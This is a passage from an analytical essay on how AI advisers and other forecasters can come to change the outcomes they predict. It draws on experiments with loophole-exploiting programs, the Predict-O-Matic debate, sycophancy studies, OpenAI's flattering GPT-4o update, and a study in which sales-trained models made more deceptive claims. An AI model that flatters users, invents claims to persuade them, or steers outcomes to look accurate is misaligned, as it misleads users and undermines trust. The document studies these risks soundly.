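This is largest at 50% and falls towards zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster who leaves a borrower's risk of failure at 4%, and says 4%, has an expected penalty of 0.038. One who can make failure 99% certain, and says 99%, has a penalty of 0.0099, about a quarter as much. (The safe rating scored better in the earlier example only because the agency could not push the risk of failure above 30%.)

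A forecaster would score just as well by making survival 99% certain, but ruining a company is often easier than saving it. A rating that makes every lender demand repayment at once could bankrupt a company within weeks, but no rating can keep a company without customers alive for long.

Influence doesn't always give a forecaster an advantage over its rivals. If two agencies rate the same borrower and one agency's rating causes it to fail, the other can forecast the failure just as well. The influential forecaster gains an advantage only if its rivals don't notice the effect in time or have different clients. A bank that predicts defaults among its own borrowers has different clients from its rivals, and so does an AI adviser that predicts what its own users will do.

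### An experiment in copying the winners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection could lead a program to exploit this kind of advantage without anyone intending it. They gave a computer program a prediction task with a loophole. In each round, the program predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so the most accurate prediction for that round was zero for both. If it predicted more than 0.5 for the first number, the second would be exactly zero in the next round.

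If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions produce an average squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the lever raises the error on that number from 1 to 1.25 but removes all the error on the other, for a total of 1.25. The program can therefore improve its score by making one forecast worse, because this makes the other number easier to predict.

Ordinary training almost never found the loophole. It adjusts the program's predictions to reduce the error in the current round, where a prediction above 0.5 only increases the error. The benefit comes a round later, and the training method doesn't connect it to the earlier prediction.

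The researchers then added population-based training, in which many versions of the program learn side by side. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the speed of learning. The researchers did not change the task or the scoring. Versions that happened to use the loophole scored better, so the method copied them, and in large populations the loophole often spread. It appeared more often when copying was more frequent and when populations were larger, because larger populations were more likely to contain an unusual version.

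In a second test with the same structure, a program could either "defect" or "cooperate", which lost it half a point immediately but earned it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained it to maximise only its current-round score, so it should always have defected, but with copying it often learned to cooperate. This happened even when the researchers scored and copied the programs after every round, apparently because a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is collecting the benefit. Without any copying, another learning method led to the same mistake in 10 of 30 runs, but only from specially chosen starting conditions.

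To counter this, the researchers moved the programs between separate copies of the environment. A program that used the loophole then made the next round easier for whichever program replaced it, and gained no advantage itself. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without copying, though in one setting programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, swapping didn't noticeably reduce how much the program changed its audience. The program predicted which articles ten types of user would click on. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With copying, the program became accurate sooner, but the audience also changed faster and users' interests shifted further. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred rounds.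 Above about 60% accuracy, programs trained with copying changed their audience more than equally accurate programs trained without it. The researchers suggest that swapping failed because the audiences had become so different that a program suited to one was badly suited to another.

The simulation had shifts in audience built into it, so it can't show how much real recommendation systems change their users. The experiments do establish that a selection step can find and spread a form of influence that ordinary training doesn't exploit.

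Unlike a real market, this training method copies a winning program exactly and ranks every program by the same score. Companies can only imitate parts of a successful rival, and their customers judge by impressions. Copying also spreads a habit much faster than the loss of clients does. A habit found only in the best fifth of the programs can spread to two-fifths in a single step, whereas the bold advisers took 20 quarters to go from half the market to three-quarters.

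The most important difference is that each program had its own environment, so it kept all the benefit of making that environment predictable. Competing forecasters usually share an environment. When a rating agency makes a government's finances more predictable, its rivals benefit too, much as the next program did under swapping. This should weaken selection for influence among agencies that rate the same borrowers. There is much less protection against such selection when an adviser has its own group of users and rivals never see the results.

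### The Predict-O-Matic

The same worry appears in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story that the AI researcher Abram Demski posted online in October 2019. The story is about a machine designed to predict as accurately as possible. People's responses to its predictions affect what happens, so it could reduce its errors by steering the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. In one passage, a group of connections inside the machine has aims of its own. The learning process keeps this group because its useful predictions more than make up for the errors it causes by manipulating people.

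Two days later John Maxwell, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), replied that an ordinary machine-learning system would probably not behave like this. Such a system looks for patterns in its data and has no special way of recognising that some of the data concern itself. Its prediction isn't available until it has finished computing it, so it can't take the prediction's effect into account unless somebody adds a procedure for doing so.

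In the discussion, Lukas Finnveden objected that this depends on how people train the system. If its predictions affect the events it is later scored on, training will favour versions whose predictions come true, including versions that make them come true. He agreed that a system trained only on events it could not affect, and then left unchanged, would probably not have this problem. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest a middle position. Even when predictions affected later events, ordinary training usually did not produce systems that exploited this, but adding a step that copied the best performers often did.

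Demski added that a system could arrive at self-fulfilling predictions without searching for them. His example was someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to do what it says. At first it predicts their existing habits. Following the predictions makes their behaviour more regular, which makes the next predictions more accurate, and so on. Maxwell later accepted a similar point in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. If people keep asking the same question, and each answer accounts for their reaction to the last, the answers can settle on a fixed point. The agency that published last year's default rate as its forecast reached 10% in this way.

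Neither the story nor the replies are evidence about real systems, but the exchange is useful for distinguishing two dangers. A machine would need to understand its own influence to plan to manipulate people, but it could drift into a fixed point with its users without that understanding.

### People who can change what they bet on

An accuracy score gives people a reason to make the world more predictable, but Demski's story also describes how a prediction market can give them a reason to make unlikely events happen. One character's example is flooding the streets with jelly beans. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 4 cents implies a chance of about 4%. Someone who can make the event 99% certain expects to receive almost $25 for every dollar spent at that price. If everybody already expected the event, the same power would earn almost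 nothing.

Nuño Sempere collected cases in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, some of which he describes as speculative. In July 2017 an unknown polling firm called Delphi Analytica reported that the singer Kid Rock was leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan by 30% to 26%. The poll appears to have been fake. The price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70, so anyone who expected the poll could have profited. Kid Rock shared the poll and soon afterwards said he would take a "hard look" at running. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the main motive was mischief, and a statement on the firm's behalf denied any intent to move the market.

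In another case, participants in a contest predicted which scientific findings other researchers would be able to reproduce. The organisers paid some prizes early, using an estimate based on the participants' own answers. In one round, they found that about a third of the entries came from a coordinated attempt to exploit this method. The people behind those entries were trying to change the standard used to judge them, which was much easier than changing the scientific results.

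More recent cases also involve outcomes that one person could easily change. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out "Bitcoin", "staking" and several other words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. He treated it as a joke. In November somebody altered the Institute for the Study of War's online map to show a Russian advance in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, just before the prediction market Polymarket settled bets that depended on the map. The institute removed the change and said it was unauthorised. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the motive was to win a bet. In February 2026 another prediction market, Kalshi, announced that it had fined and suspended a candidate for governor of California who had bet about $200 on their own race.

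These cases are good evidence that people who can influence a result sometimes have the chance to profit from it, but weak evidence that such people come to dominate prediction markets. The sums were small, and anyone who won this way repeatedly would attract attention. Insider-trading laws and exchange rules exist partly to stop such trading, so there may be few known cases because the rules work, or because few people get caught.

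Influence for profit is sometimes legal and useful. Sempere mentions the investor Daniel Loeb, who preferred to buy shares in troubled companies, replace poor managers and return the companies to profit. Loeb's forecast that a company will recover is partly a promise to make it recover. Such investors stay in business because they change outcomes, and other shareholders benefit from the recovery too. But the market would similarly reward somebody who bought shares in a company and then wrecked one of its competitors, so profit doesn't show whether the influence did any good.

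### When customers' choices become training data

Selection among AI advisers becomes training when a company updates its system using its customers' choices. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulated this. Several prediction programs began with small random samples of data. Each new user chose one program, and only that program learned from the user's data. The researchers varied how good users were at choosing a program that would be right about them.

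The programs stayed alike when users chose at random, but when users were good at choosing, small accidental differences grew into specialisms that nobody had designed. A program that happened to be slightly better for one group attracted more of that group, learned more about it and became better still. In one test, four programs learned to recognise five hand positions. Three ended up specialising in one position each and the fourth in two, and all were poor at the rest. In another test, which used census data on income, one of eight programs became better at predicting for men and another for women.

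The programs became less accurate for the population as a whole than programs trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data. Users could still benefit by picking the program that suited them. With one learning method, users of the hand-position programs got the most accurate predictions when 16 programs competed. Users had less choice when there were fewer programs, and each program had too little data to learn from when there were more.

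In the simulation, users are more likely to choose a program that is right, and no prediction changes the correct answer. It therefore shows how customers' choices can change a forecaster, but not that those choices make it more influential. For that to happen, customers would have to prefer advisers who change outcomes, or mistake the results of influence for accuracy.

Retraining a single adviser can have much the same effect as selection among many. Suppose an AI adviser gives bold answers to half of its clients and cautious answers to the other half. As in the earlier example of bold and cautious advisers, 95% of the clients who get bold answers stay for another quarter, compared with 90% of the others. At the end of each quarter, the company retrains the adviser on its conversations with the clients who stayed. After the first quarter, about 51.4% of those conversations contain bold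 answers, so the adviser learns to be bold slightly more often. After 20 rounds, it gives bold answers about 75% of the time, the same figure that selection produced among advisers who never changed.

But now the only adviser has become bolder with every client, whereas in a market of separate advisers, someone who wanted caution could still find a cautious one. The shift can also happen much faster. A company that retrains every week, with the same difference between the two groups each time, would produce the same shift in less than five months instead of five years.

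The company can at least inspect and change how it trains its adviser. It can leave client retention out of the training data, or check whether the answers that keep clients are also accurate. But if rivals keep training for retention, their clients will stay longer, and the careful company may lose market share even though its own adviser has not changed.

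## What does commercial competition reward in AI advisers?

People usually choose an AI adviser before they can tell whether its advice is good. They can judge at once whether an answer is clear, quick and agreeable, but they may not learn for months whether it was right. Experiments and one well-documented product release suggest that this favours advisers that agree with their users. Accuracy can also win customers, mostly where someone tracks it. None of this evidence shows that customers reward an adviser for changing the outcomes it forecasts.

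### Who chooses, and what they can see

An individual user can try several advisers in an evening. Some answers, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, are easy to check by trying them. But someone who asks whether to leave a job can judge little more than the tone and reasoning of the answer, and will never find out how the other choice would have turned out.

A company that buys an adviser for its staff can test more. A lender, for example, could give several systems the details of old loan applications and compare their forecasts with what happened. It has good reason to, because it loses money on bad loans. App developers, who build products on other companies' models, can run similar tests, but they earn their money from their users. If a more accurate model makes people leave the app, the developer may well choose a less accurate one.

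Advertisers choose where to spend their money, and they can see clicks and sales. A sale shows that a recommendation persuaded somebody, whether or not the product suited the buyer. When advertising funds an adviser, one party pays for a particular answer and another relies on it, much as when borrowers pay a rating agency. Advertisers need people to keep trusting the adviser, just as borrowers need investors to trust ratings. But each advertiser keeps the profit from its own sale and bears little of the harm from any loss of trust.

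### People prefer advisers that agree with them

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

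The researchers then ran three experiments, with a total of 2,405 participants, to see how people react to such endorsement. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsement rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, participants rated endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

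Participants often described the agreeable system as objective, fair or honest. Some people who choose a flattering adviser may therefore believe they are choosing an accurate one.

These experiments measured what people said they would do, and people can easily say they would return without doing so. They also compared endorsement only with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed the second problem by adding a neutral system, which presented several points of view without taking sides. Its 500 participants briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled systems, one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views, and then picked the one they would most like to go on talking to.

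People chose the agreeable system 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging system were more likely to call its advice objective. So there is some demand for advisers that disagree with people, but less than for agreeable ones.

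The preference also seems to last at least a few weeks. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations with one of the three kinds of system over three weeks. Those with the agreeable system found the conversations more helpful throughout and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. They felt more understood as time went on, although the system kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

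About 84% of the people who talked to an AI completed all twelve conversations, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the kinds of system. But the researchers paid participants a bonus for finishing, so the similar dropout rates don't show that sycophancy fails to keep users. There is now strong evidence that people like agreeable advisers, but experiments with paid volunteers can't establish how many people would cancel a subscription to get one.

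### How a flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model offered through ChatGPT, shows how users' preferences can shape a product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to the signals it used in training, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

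Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results were generally good. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real customers. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they complained about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

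OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval rather than the testers' impressions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

Two processes favoured the flattering version. OpenAI added users' ratings to the training signals, which made the model more likely to produce answers that users had approved of. It also used an A/B test to select which version to keep, whatever the reason for that version's popularity. This selection was similar to the copying step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI did not publish the size of either effect, so we cannot tell which mattered more.

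User feedback also helped end the episode. People who liked one pleasant answer might not like an adviser that praised everything, but they could notice that pattern only after using the update for a while or hearing about it from others. The quick withdrawal is evidence that embarrassment restrains AI companies, but this update was flattering enough for the public to notice. A version only slightly more agreeable than its predecessor could have gained the extra approval without an outcry.

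OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. These changes directly address what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account of the same episode, also says that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This second remedy is less convincing, because people in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study went on rating the agreeable system more highly. A company that waited three weeks before asking its users would still have heard that they liked it. Retention has the same weakness as a measure of quality.

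### Training a model on what sells

Advertisers and sellers want an adviser to persuade people, which need not involve flattery. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated what happens when developers train AI models on an audience's choices. The study tested two small models with public weights, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen (each about 8 billion parameters), on three tasks.

In the sales task, El and Zou gave a model the Amazon description of an electronic product and told it to write competing sales pitches that stayed true to the description. A different model, GPT-4o mini, then played twenty customers, taking on characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer commented on two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. The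 elections task worked the same way with candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and the social media task with news articles and simulated readers.

El and Zou then tested the trained models against the untrained ones on new material and asked GPT-4o to flag harmful content. Their best-known result, that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, combines figures from two different methods of training the same model, Llama. With the simpler method, Llama's pitches won 56.3% of the contests (50% would have been a tie), and deceptive pitches increased by 5.7%. With the method that included comments, its pitches won 55.9%, and deceptive pitches increased by 14.0%.

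The two percentages also measure different things. The 6.3% is a gain in percentage points over a tie, while the 14.0% is an increase relative to a very low starting rate. GPT-4o flagged 2.28% of the pitches before training and 2.60% afterwards, about three more in every thousand. Even so, El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the rate was exactly the same before and after training. The table shows results for the method that included comments.

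| Task and model | Contests won after training | Content flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Deceptive claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

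El and Zou call the unsupported figures disinformation. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave a toll of at least 78. The largest increase in such figures, in Qwen's social media posts, was 189% in relative terms, but Llama made up fewer figures after the same training. Populist language, such as a promise to "fight for the people", is not necessarily dishonest.

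El and Zou got clearer results when they replaced the fictional characters with simulated customers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.4% to 3.6% after training, with an increase in all three runs. Populist language also increased. Unsupported figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer. The finding about sales is therefore stronger than the widely quoted 14.0% would suggest, while some of the other findings depend on the audience.

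El and Zou also tested the trained Llama's pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants made 925 comparisons and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of them (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, without spending money or receiving a product. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material, and simulated customers couldn't find out what the case was made of and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims.

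The researchers trained the models directly to produce what the audience chose, so the study simulates explicit training on a commercial signal, not just market selection. It is most relevant to companies that retrain their models on sales or clicks, and it shows that an instruction to be truthful doesn't fully protect against commercial pressure. The companies that supply the models can also set limits. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system blocked the job, but it had no comparable rule for sales or social media.

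### When accuracy wins customers

Forecasting contests reward accuracy alone, and AI systems now do very well in them. In the Metaculus Cup, people and machines forecast a wide range of topical events over a season. An AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Only a year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville had argued that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

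Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be luck. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points. The choice of system therefore matters a good deal, and a buyer could not choose well from the tone of the answers.

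Public scores help with that choice. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks general-purpose models by name on how well they predict events. Flattery can't improve a model's place in such a ranking, though it could if the ranking were based on users' votes.

Companies that sell forecasts seem to expect accuracy to attract business. One of them, Preseen, which de Neufville works with, came third in the spring Cup. Metaculus (2026) offered only $5,000 in prizes for the autumn Cup, so companies are very unlikely to build systems that might win just for the money. Publicity is a more likely reason, though a good contest result doesn't prove that sales followed.

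Some forecasters can make money without customers by trading on their own forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that one founder's system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Another founder said that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Such a system can profit from its accuracy even if nobody else recognises it. Founders who lost money are less likely to talk about it, so these cases don't show how a typical system performs.

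Most customers have far less evidence of an adviser's accuracy than a contest organiser or a trader does. If one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, a user who asks each the same 20 yes-or-no questions will see the better adviser tie or score lower about 29% of the time. A company that tests both on 500 questions will almost never see that result. Accuracy is therefore most likely to win business from buyers who have many similar questions, get clear answers soon and lose money when they are wrong. An insurer or a trading firm fits that description much better than somebody deciding whether to move to another city.

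People who want advice usually ask what will happen if they do something, and Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* why such conditional forecasts are hard to score. If a shop owner asks whether a second branch would make money and then decides not to open it, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. If the branch opens and does well, it may be because the owner opened it only when the local economy was already improving.

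According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Researchers at the institute are testing whether AI systems can predict the effect of a decision by using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game that they can replay from the same point with one decision changed. Customers can't replay their decisions, so success in ordinary contests is only a partial guide to the advice many of them want.

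Even a careful business test can miss an adviser's influence on outcomes. A lender that tests a system on old loans knows how borrowers behaved at the interest rates it charged then. If the new system's forecasts lead the lender to charge different rates, more or fewer borrowers may default. The test can show which system best predicts defaults at the old rates, but not which system's forecasts would do the least harm.

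### Pleasing users and changing outcomes

Suppose someone asks an AI adviser whether their planned restaurant will succeed, and the answer is the yes they hoped for. They may keep using the adviser simply because the answer was encouraging. The answer may also help the restaurant succeed if it leads them to work harder or raise more money. But the adviser gains business by changing the outcome only if the owner keeps using it because the restaurant did better than it otherwise would have.

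The evidence on sycophancy almost all concerns the first of these possibilities. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people rated the AI system as soon as the conversation ended, before anything more could happen with the person they had quarrelled with. ChatGPT's users can rate an answer without having acted on it, and El and Zou's simulated customers chose a pitch without owning the product. In all these cases, people rewarded the advice itself because its consequences had not arrived yet. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study left more time for consequences, but the shift towards the agreeable system appeared early, and feeling understood accounted for much of it.

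Sycophantic advice could still change outcomes. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement made people less willing to repair a relationship. If an adviser predicted that a friend would never make peace, the user might not apologise, and the forecast could come true as a result. But the researchers did not ask the AI systems for forecasts or follow the friendships afterwards. El and Zou's sales pitches influenced choices in the simulation but could not make their own claims true, since calling a watch case silicone doesn't change what it is made of.

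A pleasing forecast can even make itself wrong. A student who is told they are certain to pass an exam may stop revising and fail. An adviser that gained users by making such forecasts would do so despite their effect on the outcome.

A company could separate these effects by randomly varying how encouraging its forecasts are, both for outcomes that users can influence, such as their own exam results, and for outcomes they can't, such as football matches. If encouragement retained users equally well in both cases, they would probably be staying because they liked being encouraged. If it retained users better for exams, the company would still have to check whether the encouraged users passed more often, since people may care more about good news when it concerns themselves.

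## Can AI advice already move the outcomes it predicts?

Automated forecasts already change some of the outcomes they predict. The best evidence comes from American housing, where a website's valuations affect sellers' asking prices and rent-setting software seems to have raised rents. Both are specialised products. General-purpose advisers such as ChatGPT have enough users to have similar effects, but the evidence below includes no measured case of one changing an event it forecast.

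### Reach, trust and agreement

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour through its predictions. Take one change the company could make, such as publishing a different forecast. Work out how far each person's behaviour would then differ from what it is now, and average over everybody. Performative power is the largest average that any available change could produce:

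*P* = largest value, over all changes *f*, of (1/*N*) Σ E[distance between *z*(*u*) and *z_f*(*u*)]

*N* is the number of people, *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, *z_f*(*u*) is what that person would do after change *f*, and E is the expected value.

Suppose a savings adviser reaches 20% of a town's savers, and half of its users would move $1,000 to another bank if it recommended that. The average change across all the town's savers is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $100 per saver. Doubling either the adviser's reach or the share of its users who follow the recommendation would double that. If a second adviser reaches a different 20%, makes the same recommendation and is followed at the same rate, the two together move $200 per saver, although each one's power is still $100.

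Hardt and colleagues proved that a company with little performative power gains little by steering people, so it may as well just predict them. Performative power therefore limits how much accuracy an adviser could gain by changing outcomes. In their model, competition reduces this power, and two companies with identical services may have none. But the model only covers people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a company's algorithm, such as a higher score, and not people who follow advice because they believe it.

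### How many people ask, and how many follow

According to the polling centre AP-NORC (2026), the share of American adults who use AI chatbots every day rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Daily use of AI search results rose from 7% to 15%.

Far fewer people ask AI about voting. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share at 8% of adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll that asked a broader question, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Neither figure indicates how many people ask about pensions or chest pain, which can worry people at any time of year.

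Even 8% could matter in a close race. If those people vote at the same rate as everyone else, and chatbots persuade one in twenty of them to switch to the same candidate, the margin between two candidates moves by 0.8 percentage points. If the chatbots persuade people to switch to different candidates, most of the switches cancel out.

How readily people follow an algorithm depends on what following it requires of them. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) tested this with search engines, using a browser extension that rearranged results at random. The extension collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people over five months. Google's first result lost 42% of its clicks when it was moved down one place, and more than half when it was moved down two. Because the order was random, the change in position must have caused the loss.

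Clicking is free, though, and people are more careful when money is involved. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) cites research in which Airbnb hosts made only limited use of the prices that the company's algorithm recommended. Neither result necessarily applies to a chatbot, because a chatbot gives its reasons and answers objections.

### Many small advisers can act like a large one

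Suppose a million investors ask an AI adviser about the same share, and one in ten acts on the answer by buying or selling $1,000 worth. If they all use one adviser, its advice moves $100 million in one direction. If the investors are split equally among fifty advisers, each adviser moves only $2 million. When the fifty answers are independent, and as likely to be "buy" as "sell", most of the trades cancel and the typical net trade is about $14 million. When all fifty advisers agree, the net trade is $100 million again, and it affects the price as much as if one adviser had advised everyone.

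Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two advisers' answers and *N* is the number of advisers, their typical net effect, as a share of what one large adviser would have, is

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*).

| Correlation between advisers | Typical net trade, 50 advisers | Typical net trade, 1,000 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14 million | $3 million |
| 0.2 | $46 million | $45 million |
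| 0.5 | $71 million | $71 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million |

If advisers' answers are even slightly correlated, dividing the market among more advisers does little to reduce their combined effect on outcomes. A regulator who measured each company's performative power separately would miss this effect, because no single adviser controls more than $2 million.

### Home valuations and sale prices

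Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated estimate of market value, called a Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. A home with a high Zestimate usually sells for a high price, but both may reflect features of the home, such as a good kitchen. To isolate the effect of the estimate, Fu and colleagues used Zillow's algorithm updates in April, June and October 2019 as a natural experiment, because many estimates jumped although the homes had not changed.

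In data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1% higher Zestimate led sellers to ask 0.73% more. Among homes with the same asking price, it also raised the sale price by 0.08%. This is good causal evidence, because it would mislead only if buyers and sellers began valuing the same home features differently just when the algorithm changed, which is unlikely.

The second figure leaves out any effect that works through the asking price. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) estimates that about 15% of an error in the Zestimate passes into the sale price, though it has to assume that these errors are unrelated to anything local buyers and sellers know. By that estimate, if Zillow values a home at $420,000 when it would otherwise sell for $400,000, the home sells for about $403,000. The valuation then looks $17,000 too high instead of $20,000 too high, because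 it raised the sale price it is judged against.

Zillow uses a home's asking and sale prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones nearby, so an error in one estimate could in principle spread through a neighbourhood. Fu and colleagues found that such errors soon fade. Each step passes on only part of the error, as with the sovereign downgrades whose effects died out, and averaging over several homes cancels some of what is left. They checked this against the first weeks of the pandemic in 2020, which temporarily pushed some local markets up and others down. The gaps between those markets closed within a few months.

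The influence may be useful on balance. NYU Stern summarises a study that estimates Zestimates increase sellers' profits by 4.4% and buyers' gains by 5.9%, mainly by making both sides less uncertain about what a home is worth. Homes whose Zestimates are too low may still sell for less.

### Rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each vacant apartment every day. Landlords can ignore the recommendation (Fortune, 2025). A recommended rent is partly a forecast of what tenants will pay, and it can come true because neighbouring landlords receive similar advice. If one building raises its rent from $1,500 to $1,550, tenants may move next door, but more of them will stay and pay if the building next door also charges $1,550.

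In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. Part of the software's effect was harmless. In the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software cut their rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. A program that simply reacted faster to the market could have produced both results.

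Where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. This is harder to explain by faster reactions alone, which should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. Rising costs could also produce this pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim modelled tenants' choices in ten cities to test whether users of the same product priced as if maximising their joint profit or as if each were maximising its own. Joint pricing fitted the data better for each product in the period before RealPage bought its main rival in December 2017.

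They estimate that this added $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million apartments. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) had earlier given a much higher estimate, which NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* reports as $70 a month. Both estimates were meant to isolate the effect of coordination, so the gap between them shows that the size of that effect is uncertain.

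The cause is less certain here than with home valuations, because inferring it depends on a model of tenants and landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and did not observe anyone coordinating. Landlords who pool their information might also change their rents without colluding. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a way to distinguish the two explanations.

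The legal settlements don't resolve this. In November 2025 RealPage agreed with the Justice Department to stop using competitors' current private data in its recommendations and train its software only on private data at least a year old. A judge later approved the agreement, according to WSOC-TV. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that in October 2026 another court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a class action by tenants. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

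Of the cases here, rent software comes closest to rewarding a forecaster for changing outcomes, because the landlords who pay for it benefit from higher rents. All twenty of the largest management companies had adopted such software, but they may have bought it only because it responds to the market more quickly. Landlords without the software also benefit when their neighbours charge more, which weakens the reason to subscribe.

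Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant sign of coordination between users of the two rival products. If AI advisers work the same way, the number of separate models matters more than the number of apps built on them. But language models learn from much of the same public text, so models from different suppliers might still give similar answers. The rent data don't show how similar those answers are, or whether investors who consult the models trade alike. Researchers could measure the similarity by asking each model the same questions about several hundred shares on the same day. To compare investors' trades, they would need brokers' records of who used which adviser, and when.

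### Forecasts that decide who gets treated

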